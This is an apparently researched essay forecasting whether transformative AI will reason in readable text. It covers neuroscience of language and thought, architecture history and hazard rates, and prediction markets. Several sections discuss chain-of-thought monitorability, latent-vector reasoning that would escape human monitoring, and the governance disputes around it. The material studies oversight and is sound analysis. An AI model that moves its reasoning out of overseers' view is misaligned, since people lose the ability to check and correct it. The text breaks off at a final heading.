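Thinking mostly doesn't rely on the brain's language network. Fedorenko and colleagues review experiments in which this network was largely inactive during arithmetic, formal logic, difficult memory tasks and reading computer code. Other areas were active instead, many of them in the "multiple demand network", which responds to hard problems of many kinds. The result for code is especially relevant to AI research because language models process programs as text, while a programmer's language network hardly responds to them.

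*A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025) points out that a brain scan can't show whether a task requires the areas that are active during it. Brain damage gives better evidence. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, can still do arithmetic, make plans, follow logical arguments and work out what someone else believes. Conversely, some people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome have nearly typical language but an intellectual disability.

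*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* shows why researchers need evidence from both brain scans and people with brain damage. When healthy people judged pictures of events, their language networks responded, so a scan alone would have suggested that they needed language for the task. But two people with extensive damage to the network could still do it. Neither could name any of the pictures aloud, and one could write the names of only 2 out of 60. But both could still match words to pictures, so they had not lost language completely.

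Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, studied logical reasoning using brain scans and tests of people with severe language impairments. According to MIT's *Separating logic and language*, people with these impairments could do well on the logic tasks, and the scans showed that logical reasoning did not use the brain's language areas.

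Mole and colleagues tested 247 patients with damage on one side of the brain. Patients with damage to the right frontal lobe did worse on analogies than those with damage to the left, although most people's language areas are on the left. On deduction, patients with right frontal damage did worse only when the question had no definite answer. For example, if all you know is that Sarah is smarter than both Diane and Heather, you can't tell whether Diane is smarter than Heather.

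### What words may add

Not all studies of aphasia find that reasoning survives. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* searched large sets of patients for people who reasoned well despite severe language impairment and found no clear cases. In one test, patients sorted cards by rules they had to discover for themselves. About 70% completed at least two of the six categories, but nobody with a severe language impairment did. Patients who had mainly lost grammar often did well, which suggests that word meanings matter more than grammar for this kind of problem.

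Fedorenko and colleagues reply that the brain areas for language and reasoning lie close together, so one stroke can damage both. That could explain why patients with severe aphasia often reason poorly. A few clear cases of intact reasoning prove that people can reason with very little language, but not that language never helps.

Some tests may also involve language even though they contain no words. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, a brain-imaging study of people whose first language is a sign language, argues this about a test in which people put pictures in order to tell a story.

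Inner speech seems to help with some tasks and not others. In 2024, Nedergaard and Lupyan compared people who reported little inner speech with people who reported a lot. Those with little were worse at remembering words and judging rhymes, but about as good at switching between tasks.

The best evidence that words supply tools for thought comes from research on number words. In 2008, Frank, Everett, Fedorenko and Gibson tested the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no words for exact numbers. The Pirahã could match a row of objects one for one while they could see it, but made mistakes when they had to remember how many there were. Number words apparently let people store an exact quantity and use it later, much as written notes do for a model.

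Fedorenko and colleagues accept that symbols can compress information in this way, but say the symbols need not be linguistic. A person can use "9" instead of "nine", and arithmetic with digits doesn't engage the language network. That is a good reply in a debate about human language, but it doesn't affect Roger's question, because a digit is a token that people can read, and a model that reasons in equations and code is therefore still reasoning in text.

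Words can also help children learn to reason. Calling a large object "daddy" and a small one "baby" can help a child notice relative size and solve problems that depend on it. Some deaf children with hearing parents spend years with almost no language, because they can't hear speech and nobody around them signs. They develop some kinds of reasoning late, but can still learn mathematics and follow chains of cause and effect. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is an important source of knowledge but not a requirement for complex thought.

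Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, replies that language creates thoughts, and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. This describes a language model quite well, whether or not it is true of people, because a chain of thought is a message from each forward pass to later ones. Such a message needs to be easy to produce, easy to understand and resistant to noise, which is how Fedorenko and colleagues describe human language.

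Still, language evolved to suit people. Speakers tend to keep related words close together because long gaps between them are hard to follow, but a model's attention mechanism can link words thousands of tokens apart. A code designed for models could therefore be quite different from English, as Silver and Sutton expect.

### A child's eyes and a model's text

LeCun often compares the text a language model learns from with what a child sees by the age of four. The table shows the assumptions in two sets of his slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) and *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), and the totals calculated from them.

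| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of training text | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text, bytes | 20 trillion | 90 trillion |
| Hours awake by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Optic nerve fibers, both eyes | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per fiber per second | 10 | 1 |
| Total visual input, bytes | 1,150 trillion | 115 trillion |
| Visual input compared with text | 58 times as much | 1.3 times as much |

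In 2024, LeCun rounded the child's data advantage over the model to 50 times and said a child has taken in more data than the model after 300 hours. With the 2026 figures, this takes about 12,500 hours, or more than three years of waking life. Larger training sets account for some of the change, but most of it comes from a lower estimate of how much data each nerve fiber carries.

The lower estimate is better. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* cites measurements from guinea pigs that suggest about 10 bits per second per fiber, or a little over one byte. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* gives about 2 million bytes per second for both eyes, which is also about one byte per fiber.

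*Dissolving* also counts the second eye as adding only 20%, because both eyes see nearly the same scene. It estimates that a child takes in about 300 trillion bytes through the eyes by age 12, roughly four times the storage size of the largest open training sets. The ratio rises to 15 if text is measured by its information content, because text is easy to compress. Neither ratio fully accounts for repetition in what a child sees, such as the same bedroom every morning.

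When Lex Fridman suggested that language packs a lot of knowledge into few bytes, LeCun replied that the environment is much richer than anything language can express (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He may be right, but counting bytes doesn't measure how much of that richness a mind needs.

People born blind are the best evidence that human intelligence doesn't need most of the brain's sensory data. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, makes this point in a comment on *Dissolving*. He recalls, without having checked the figure, that vision supplies more than 99% of that data. Yet people born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as intelligent as anyone else, except where the missing sense matters directly. If vision supplies 99%, the other senses deliver only about a trillion bytes by age four on LeCun's 2026 figures, or about one eightieth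 of the language model's training text.

So people can become intelligent without a large amount of visual data. But a blind child still touches things, moves around, and feels or hears the results of their actions, so the example doesn't prove that text is enough. LeCun's more basic claim is that intelligence needs some grounding in an environment, which could be simulated.

But language models train on far more words than children hear. Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five. The 30 trillion training tokens in LeCun's comparison are about 20 trillion words, over 300,000 times as many.

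*Dissolving* attributes much of this gap to what people already know. A child who hears the word "zebra" can already recognize animals and stripes, and only has to attach a name. In one experiment, researchers removed familiar cues from a video game, for example by making useful objects look like plain blocks. With the main cues hidden, players took more than 20 minutes to finish a game that normally took under two.

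Byrnes thinks people and known algorithms still learn in importantly different ways. People can learn to drive in about 30 hours after 18 years of general experience. Byrnes argues that no known general-purpose algorithm could do the same, even after similar experience.

### Slow neurons and separate thoughts

In Roger's comparison with the brain, if each neural step takes a millisecond, 100,000 steps in a row take 100 seconds. People working on a hard problem rarely go that long without a thought they could put into words. Partly because conscious thoughts seem discrete, Roger suspects that human reasoning involves something like sampling, in which the brain settles on one thought and continues from there.

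Some evidence supports this idea. *The best game in town* reviews evidence that adults, infants and animals use mental representations with discrete parts that combine according to rules. Philosophers call such a system a language of thought. It is distinct from English and other spoken languages, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares it to a computer's machine language. *Seeing inferences* found that when people drew a simple conclusion from watching a scene, their brain activity was much like that in verbal reasoning. The paper suggests that both use logical forms that don't depend on words. A machine that reasoned in such a private code would fail Roger's test.

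The bigger problem is that discrete thoughts in a brain are not bottlenecks. A person's neural activity continues after each thought and affects the next one, as do any words the person has just said or imagined. Roger's definition excludes any such channel alongside the text, so a human brain would fail to meet it after 100 seconds even if the person described every step aloud. In this respect the brain is more like LIFT, which passes a vector along with each token, than like GPT-3.

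A millisecond per step is also a fast estimate. A nerve impulse lasts about that long, but a neuron often needs several more milliseconds to gather enough input to fire. At 10 milliseconds per step, a brain would take about 17 minutes to reach the limit, which is still short compared with a day's research.

People's impressions of their own thinking are inconclusive evidence. LeCun told Fridman that imagining a water bottle turned 90 degrees has nothing to do with language, and that thinking about mathematics is much the same in French and English. Roger's thoughts seem discrete, while LeCun's often seem wordless. Both descriptions could be accurate, because people notice only some of what their brains do.

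Writing is a closer human parallel to a chain of thought. People write down intermediate results in a long calculation, and researchers depend on notes, code and papers to continue work that began months earlier or in another lab. This supports using text for memory and communication, even if most of the thinking between notes is wordless.

### What brains can show about machines

The human brain shows that a physical system can do research without putting all its reasoning into words. An AI could therefore do the same, but engineers may not find that kind of AI first. Labs have trillions of words and a proven way to learn from them, whereas nobody understands how the brain learns well enough to copy it.

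Predictions based on the brain have also gone wrong. In the 2024 slides, LeCun compared language models to the brain's classic speech areas and asked what would do the work of the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning. He said the models were not good for reasoning, planning or mathematics. In his April 2026 slides, he acknowledged that AI could write code and win mathematics olympiads, and asked why it still couldn't clear a dinner table. By then, a network trained on language had learned to do tasks that the human language network does not perform.

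LeCun still says human-level AI "will require real world data, sensory inputs" (*AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field*, The Brown Daily Herald, 2026), but Roger's threshold is narrower.

Byrnes guesses that a brain-like algorithm, once someone discovers it, could train a human-level AI on a single gaming graphics card. This view would matter more for the forecast because such a discovery could make language models obsolete very quickly, with little warning from current trends.

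*Dissolving* disagrees, and attributes most of the gap in learning to known causes. One is size. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, perhaps 15 times the number of parameters in the largest language models. But size can explain only a small part of the gap. By the Chinchilla formula, even a model with unlimited parameters would need about a quarter of Chinchilla's training text to predict equally well, and a child hears thousands of times fewer words than that.

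*Dissolving* predicts that labs will close much of the remaining gap by adding world models, replay of past experience and continual learning, which would mainly require more computation. Labs could add these to language models without replacing the models, although continual learning alone could make a system fail Roger's test.

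## How often architectures change, and what pushes them

Byrnes imagines a sudden discovery that displaces the leading design. In both language processing and computer vision, the leading design has already changed twice since the early 2000s. Those changes give a rough hazard rate, the chance per year that a change happens, given that it has not happened yet. The rate depends heavily on what counts as a change, and most changes so far had no effect on whether AI reasons in words.

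### The designs that have led

In the decade before 2014, the best translation programs were statistical. They stored tables of phrases with possible translations and chose among them using counts from translated texts. In 2014, researchers used recurrent neural networks to handle the whole translation. These networks read a sentence one word at a time and update a running state.

Recurrent networks at first barely beat the older statistical method of translation. The lecture slides *Attention & Transformers* compare scores on an English-to-French test, where a higher score means more overlap with human translations. Moses, the standard statistical program, scored 33.3. One early recurrent network scored about 17, and a combination of five larger ones scored 34.8.

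A recurrent network had to compress the whole sentence into its running state, so it performed worse on long sentences. Also in 2014, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention, which let the network refer to every word of the original sentence as it produced its output. In June 2017, a team at Google published the transformer, which kept attention and dropped the recurrence. It could process all the words of a training text at once, and within about two years most language research used it.

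Products changed more slowly. Google Translate adopted recurrent networks in late 2016. In 2020 it used a transformer to read each sentence but still used a recurrent network to write the translation, because the recurrent network ran faster than a transformer at that step.

Computer vision programs relied on hand-designed features, such as detectors for edges and corners, until 2012, when a convolutional network called AlexNet won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Convolutional networks slide the same small filters across every part of a picture. They led for about eight years, until Google researchers showed in late 2020 that a transformer trained on enough pictures could match or beat them. Convolutional networks remained in use, and a modernized version from 2022 did about as well as transformers of similar size.

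### How many changes that makes

| What counts as a change | Changes | Years | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new main design in language processing, 2004–2026 | 2 | 23 | 9% |
| A new main design in vision, 2004–2026 | 2 | 23 | 9% |
| A replacement for the transformer in language processing, since June 2017 | 0 | 9.5 | about 5% |
| Any major change to the networks used for language, 2014–2026 | 6 | 13 | 46% |

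The third row has zero changes in 9.5 years, which gives a rate of zero. That is surely too low, and a common correction is to count half a change instead. The true rate could still be much higher. Even with a 27% chance of being replaced each year, the transformer would have about a 1 in 20 chance of lasting 9.5 years.

The last row counts recurrent translation, attention, the transformer, networks with many experts, hybrids with kinds of attention that need less computation, and recurrent depth. Someone else could easily make the list longer or shorter. In *A History of Large Language Models*, Gundersen (2025) organizes the same history around distributed representations, transducers, attention, the transformer and generative pretraining. That list mixes network designs with ways of representing and learning language.

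The two fields aren't independent either, because vision took its latest design from language processing. A range of 5% to 10% seems fair for the chance that a main design is replaced in a given year.

### The Frankle–Rush wager

Two AI researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, made a bet in 2022 that tests this rate. The proposition, as stated in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, is that a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the best results on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing on January 1, 2027. Frankle bet for it and Rush against it.

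Frankle is very likely to win the bet, which has less than four weeks left. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues wrote in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the transformer underlies nearly all frontier AI systems. The main change outsiders suspect in GPT-6 Astra reuses a transformer's layers. Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) asked about December 2025, when transformers were still ahead.

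Forecasters on Metaculus gave Frankle's side of the wager a 72% chance in October 2024, then 90%, and then 98% in late 2025, when the figure came from 19 people. Bettors on Manifold gave it only 64% in April 2026. Loose rules may explain some of this gap. One bettor asked whether networks with many experts count as transformers. The answer, given after a conversation with Rush, was that they do if the experts are transformers. Another asked about hybrids and got a vaguer answer, that a transformer can have added components if these would not be breakthroughs by themselves.

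Other Manifold questions use different criteria for what counts as a transformer. *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* requires attention layers to do most of the combining of information from different tokens, and accepts linear attention, a variant that takes less computation. *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* allows changes to how layers connect, which seems to cover loops. It will resolve only once information about the winning model's architecture is available. The wager is also hard to settle without such information, and the companies with the best models keep their designs secret.

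A win for Frankle would not narrow the estimate of the hazard rate much. Transformers had about a 79% chance of surviving the four and a half years of the bet at a rate of 5% a year, and about a 65% chance at 9%.

### Hybrids and state-space models

The most common challenge to the transformer comes from the amount of computation attention needs. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Gwern, who reviewed ways around this limit, says it is why early transformers could not process whole books.

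Attention also takes a lot of memory. A network of GPT-3's dimensions stores two vectors of 12,288 numbers in each of 96 layers for every token. At two bytes per number, that is 4.7 million bytes per token, or 47 billion for a 10,000-token chain of thought, which is more than half the memory of an 80-gigabyte chip. Newer models can store much less per token, but they also handle longer texts and many users at once.

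Linear attention replaces the growing store with a running state of fixed size. State-space layers, such as those in the 2023 design Mamba, do much the same with a different update rule. With either, the thousandth token takes no more computation than the tenth. But a fixed state can't hold every detail of a long text, so most designers keep some ordinary attention layers for exact recall. If three quarters of the layers in the GPT-3 example used a running state, the store for 10,000 tokens would shrink to about 12 billion bytes.

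Many developers of downloadable models have tried such hybrids. AI21's Jamba (2024) has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses linear attention in three layers out of four, and IBM and Nvidia have released hybrids with state-space layers. Gwern's *‘self-attention’ directory* lists two more, MiniMax-01 and Hymba. Hymba is a small model that runs attention and state-space processing side by side within a layer. MiniMax returned to full attention in a later model, M2, after finding that the layers requiring less computation did worse on difficult reasoning. Hybrids are well established among open models but haven't displaced ordinary transformers. Outsiders can't tell how much the leading closed models use them.

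Under the definition in Manifold's AGI question, Qwen3-Next is a transformer and Jamba is not, though the two replace attention with closely related calculations. This distinction hardly matters for Roger's question, because both models still choose a token at the end of every forward pass and, on a sensible count of their state updates, neither comes near Roger's limit. Rush could have won the bet without affecting Roger's question. A lab could also keep the transformer but fail Roger's test by adding a channel like LIFT's.

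Hybrids may even help text survive. They make long written reasoning cheaper, which gives labs less reason to replace it.

### A hazard rate for leaving text

The relevant rate for Roger's question is the yearly chance that the leading systems begin to fail the test. Neither architecture replacement in language processing caused this. The 2017 change moved systems toward passing, because a recurrent network carries its state directly from word to word and the transformer removed that path.

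If the transformer has a 5% to 10% chance of being replaced each year, and a third to a half of the plausible replacements would do their long reasoning in vectors, then the chance that a new architecture brings in such reasoning is about 2% to 5% a year. The fractions are guesses, since no past replacement did its long reasoning in vectors.

Labs can also fail the test while keeping the transformer, by adding a vector channel beside the words or by updating the weights during a task. No leading lab has announced either in a released model. That is only weak evidence that they won't, because labs have trained models to write long chains of thought only since 2024 and had little use for an alternative before then. Adding another 1% to 10% a year for these changes seems reasonable, which brings the total to roughly 3% to 15% a year. A figure near the top of that range is more suitable for someone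 who expects labs to solve continual learning soon.

These rates come from years when people did nearly all the research. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), Pachocki thinks AI may help discover improvements to pretraining as early as 2027. If research went twice as fast, one year might bring as many design changes as two do now.

But much of that effort could go elsewhere. A bettor in the Manifold market on the wager gave up a bet against transformers, expecting researchers to mostly abandon the search for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning. Pachocki similarly credits most progress to computing power and sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way.

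### What keeps labs using text

The chips that labs buy are best at multiplying large matrices, which is most of what a transformer does. Engineers have also spent years writing software to train transformers and run them for millions of users. A new design has to beat transformers that already benefit from this hardware, software and tuning. ByteDance's team ran into this problem when it tried reinforcement learning on its looped Ouro models.

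This favors the transformer more than it favors text. Hybrid and looped models run on the same chips, and so does a model that feeds vectors instead of text back into itself, though it is slow to pretrain. The software advantage will probably also shrink as AI does more of the programming, because rewriting a training system for a new design will cost less.

Human writing is a stronger reason for labs to stay with text, because it already gives a model a language to reason in. Labs would have to pay for extra training to teach the model a better medium.

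Users also ask questions in ordinary language, and compilers, search engines and most web services take text. But users and tools need text only for input and output, so a model could think in vectors for an hour and then write a program. Customers might not notice, because OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning from them since o1-preview. Pachocki says it did so mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to look good, and also to stop other companies from training on it.

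### What would draw labs away

The strongest commercial reason to switch architectures is the cost of running models. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach puts OpenAI's 2024 spending on running its models at $2.3 billion, 15 times what it spent on training GPT-4.5. One training run is only part of a lab's research budget, but the comparison shows why a lab would accept a more difficult design to make each answer cheaper.

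The saving depends on how much the new design shortens the written reasoning. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer. If a looped version uses twice as much computation per token, it has to cut the reasoning below 4,750 tokens to save any computation. With 4,000 tokens of reasoning, the reasoning and answer together take 14% less computation.

Looping layers also saves memory for a model's weights. Understanding AI suggests that 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as 200 separate layers. That is probably optimistic as a general rule, because the formula that Schwethelm and colleagues fitted makes 100 layers looped twice worth about 138 separate ones. Even so, a company short of memory might prefer 100 looped layers to 138 ordinary ones.

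Competition makes such savings hard to refuse. If one lab gets better answers for less money, its rivals have to match it or justify higher prices to customers. A columnist in Mint argues that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set off a more dangerous race by using the technique in Astra. Hashim reports that some safety researchers see any such step as a point of no return that no company should pass, because the first lab to do so makes it harder for others to hold back.

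OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, and cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

Some of the people making these decisions also expect someone to find a better design. Dubach quotes Altman telling students that someone will find an architecture "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs", the recurrent networks of the 2010s. Altman did not say whether the new architecture would reason in words.

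### Readable reasoning as a safety aid

The main noncommercial reason to keep text is that people can check it. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, named new architectures as one of several threats to this advantage. They asked developers to consider readability when deciding whether to train or release a model. A developer that chose an architecture whose reasoning people could not follow might explain why in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model.

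They did not ask for a firm commitment to protect written reasoning in its current form. They thought such a commitment could get in the way of better safety methods, though they were far from sure.

Astra is the first major test of the recommendation. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that the model's reasoning was substantially harder for people to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, but its researchers reportedly limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, so the safety motive seems to have affected how far OpenAI went.

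In an essay published on September 6, three days after the launch, Pachocki writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how confident developers are that they can monitor their models. He wants companies' safety policies to become widely mandated requirements that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He says OpenAI will hold back further scaling when necessary, but he makes no promise about architecture.

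Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all co-authors of the 2025 paper. In an open letter, they wrote that as long as AI companies rely on monitoring for safety, they "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability". Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors and to let its researchers talk openly with other safety organizations.

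Korbak believes the dismissal was a response to months of raising concerns about monitoring. OpenAI denies this. In its October 9 reply, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It also agreed with them that preserving the ability to monitor frontier models requires "an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI".

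The researchers and OpenAI disagree more than this suggests. The researchers wanted OpenAI and other companies to stop making the problem worse now, but in its reply OpenAI named no design it would avoid in the meantime. The blogger Zvi adds in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would have expressed strong support for the letter's requests whether or not it was sincere.

### Whether any commitment was binding by December 2026

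No law or public contract appears to have required any leading lab to keep its models' reasoning readable as of early December 2026.

Congress was considering several broader bills. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require ways to shut systems down. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, permanently banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI until a new federal department writes safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). That bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide reported on it in *A new bill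 could ban powerful AI in the US*.

None of these bills, as described in the coverage, contains a rule about the medium in which a model reasons, though an auditor or a new department could write one later. In *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, Galetti (2026) argues that the loss of readable reasoning makes cooperation between the two governments urgent. Galetti also speculates, without direct evidence, that OpenAI might prefer not to know what its models are thinking before it sells shares to the public.

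Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on November 30 for mandatory risk assessments and independent audits, among other measures. He argued that only a law could make every company comply. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, also quotes David Sacks, a presidential adviser, who objects that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but smaller companies can't.

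The main agreement between the companies and the US government is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it at the White House on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It has no formal means of enforcement (Reuters, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*). In early December the White House announced that the companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31 and have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The announced steps include monitoring whether models enter computer systems unexpectedly, but none concerns keeping the models' reasoning in words.

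OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a narrower agreement, which would be legally binding, to test each other's commercial models, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. The tests might show that a model had become harder to understand, but the reported terms would not stop its developer from selling it.

On November 22, Pachocki made the proposal closest to a rule on readable reasoning. He asked developers to agree on limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reports that Altman endorsed the idea, but that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a starting date.

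The limits would rest partly on perplexity. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's, so equal perplexity per token would not mean equal ability. Exame raises the more relevant problem that training after pretraining can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured earlier. A lab could therefore teach a model to reason in vectors at that stage and stay within the perplexity limit, unless the change showed up in the other measurements Pachocki wants.

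Even a strict version might protect text only for a while. Pachocki says labs could go past the first limit after reaching a milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He also hopes to train monitors with direct access to a network's internals. If such a monitor worked as well on vectors as on words, labs would lose their main safety reason for keeping the words.

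## What surveys, markets and individual forecasters say

Very few people have given a numerical forecast for Roger's exact question. Many more have forecast what kind of system the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be, where AGI means roughly an AI that can match people at most mental work. Their answers range from 19% to 95% in favor of something like today's systems, mostly because they were answering different questions.

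### Roger's market and its two companions

The Manifold market *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?* stood at 56% with nine traders in May 2025, and at 47% with ten traders by December. Total trading grew from 183 to 208 mana, Manifold's play money, so at most 25 mana of trading moved the price nine points. Manifold offers new users 1,000 mana, almost five times the total traded on this question.

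One new bettor with a small stake could explain the fall, so it doesn't show that opinion changed. Yes-or-no markets on Manifold normally open at 50%, and a market with so little trading would probably stay near that price whatever most forecasters thought. Both prices also predate the September 2026 reports about GPT-6 Astra.

Roger wrote two more questions about weaker systems, expecting them to resolve sooner, according to *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*. Both use the same two conditions for "primarily using text". Manifold's *Will the first AI to pass a 2-hour adversarial Turing test* concerns a conversation in which AI experts try to expose the machine and may send it text, pictures and sound. The price was 65% in November 2025, with five traders. Manifold's *Will the first AI to achieve 90% accuracy at interview APPS problems* concerns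 an AI that gets 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming set right on its first submission. That price was 83% in December 2025, with two traders.

Neither question had resolved by those dates. Models now program so well that some system has very likely reached the APPS standard, but Roger would still have to decide which system reached it first and how that system computed.

Both questions require a system to use at least a million serial operations per answer, so they could also resolve "no" because a system uses too few, whether or not it uses vectors. A model of GPT-3's depth needs about 2,600 tokens to perform a million serial operations. Few chat replies are that long, and a strong model might solve an easy programming problem in a few hundred tokens. An AI that automates research is much less likely to fall short of this threshold.

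The three prices fall as the task gets harder, from 83% to 65% to 47%. We would expect this if harder tasks come later and labs have another chance each year to move away from text. But three random prices would fall in that order one time in six.

### Why a bet that runs to 2100 attracts little money

Suppose a bettor thinks text has a 60% chance and buys "yes" at 47%. The bettor expects to get back 1.28 mana for each mana bet. That is a gain of about 5% a year if the market pays out after five years, but about 0.3% a year if it pays out in 2100. The bettor could instead put the mana into a market that resolves next month.

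Roger's market resolves as soon as a system crosses the threshold, so people who expect transformative AI soon have more reason to bet than people who expect it late. Those who expect it soon probably also think it is more likely to be built mainly on text, because labs would have less time to replace text. If so, the market price is somewhat higher than the average forecaster's estimate would be.

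Winnings in mana, Manifold's play money, are worth something only if the bettor still wants them after AI has transformed the world. One commenter told the creator of a Manifold market on superintelligence, which closes in 2999, that there would be nothing to decide because "you'll be dead from the ASI".

Bettors also have to guess how one judge, Roger, will rule. He might have to decide decades from now, based on speculation about a secret design. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids relying on one person. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a wave in which panelists forecast whether more than half of them would one day agree that AGI exists. A vote might also work for Roger's speed-up condition, but it would not reveal how many operations a company's model runs between words.

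Roger's market also has no rule for what happens if transformative AI doesn't arrive by 2100, which makes its price harder to interpret. The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If Roger's bettors gave transformative AI the same chance and expected the market to resolve "no" without it, a price of 47% would imply a 59% chance of text if transformative AI arrives. If they expected Roger to cancel the market instead, the price would imply a 47% chance.

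### What kind of system the first AGI will be

In *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, Barnett asked forecasters on Metaculus a much broader question. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, so it covers language models, JEPAs and AlphaZero. In November 2024 the median forecast among 267 forecasters was 95%, but the mean was 85%, so some must have thought it far less likely.

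Manifold has several narrower questions, including *Will the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) be a large language model (LLM)?*, *Will tweaking current Large Language Models (LLMs) lead us to achieving AGI*, and *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?* The table gives their prices beside Barnett's, with some titles shortened.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Will the first AGI be based on deep learning? | 95% | November 2024 |
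| Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI? | 74%, then 55% | July and December 2025 |
| Will the first AGI be a transformer model? | 51%, then 44% | February 1 and 23, 2026 |
| Will the first AGI be a large language model? | 47%, then 48% | July and December 2025 |
| Will the first artificial superintelligence be a large language model? | 41%, then 39% | July and December 2025 |
| Will tweaking current LLMs lead to AGI? | 19% | May 2026 |

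These figures can nearly all be right at once. Suppose there are 100 possible futures, and the first AGI uses deep learning in 95 of them and is a language model in 48. In 38 of those 48, it reasons in text, while in the other ten it has a vector channel or keeps changing its weights. In nine more futures, the first AGI is another kind of system that writes out its reasoning, perhaps a text diffusion model. The first AGI then reasons in text in 47 of the 100 futures, which matches Roger's price. The 38 and the nine are invented, and AGI is a different threshold from Roger's, but the example shows that a 95% chance of deep learning is compatible with almost any probability for text.

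The gap between 55% and 19% comes largely from wording. One commenter complained that the question about what LLMs are "capable" of could hardly ever resolve "no", because it would stay open until some AGI could settle it as "yes". Another doubted that OpenAI's agents were still purely language models, and compared the language model to a car's motor, which needs a gearbox to be of much use. By contrast, the "tweaking" market resolves "no" if AGI requires any new model or technology outside the current framework, but it allows separate models for images and sound as long as decisions go through the language model.

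The market price is lower for superintelligence than for AGI, which makes sense if superintelligence arrives later. One commenter expected people to build AGI and AGI to build superintelligence, with a design nobody today could guess. The superintelligence price is weak evidence, though, because only eight people had traded, for a total of 63 mana.

Manifold's transformer market is better designed than most because bets are void if no AGI exists by 2049. Its price therefore estimates the chance that AGI will use a transformer if it arrives by then. Even so, the price fell seven points in three weeks.

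The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked about fixed dates instead. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs* is a market on whether the best AI system will be "recognizable as (a slight modification of)" the language models of 2024. A system qualifies if someone who knew Llama 3 would see it as an improved version of that model. Diffusion and state-space models count as new architectures. In November 2025 the price was 80% for January 1, 2027, and 52% for January 1, 2030, with four traders.

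A fall from 80% to 52% in three years implies a hazard rate of about 13% a year, above the 5% to 10% that the history of language and vision models suggests. The first date is now less than four weeks away, and the best systems are still recognizable as transformers, even if Astra loops some of its layers. So a bettor who accepted both probabilities in 2025 should now give about 65% (52/80) for 2030.

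Skeptical forecasts about the transformer have done badly so far. In October 2024, 61 forecasters on Metaculus gave an 85% chance that designs derived from the transformer would still be the best for language in December 2025, and they were.

### The market on latent reasoning by 2030

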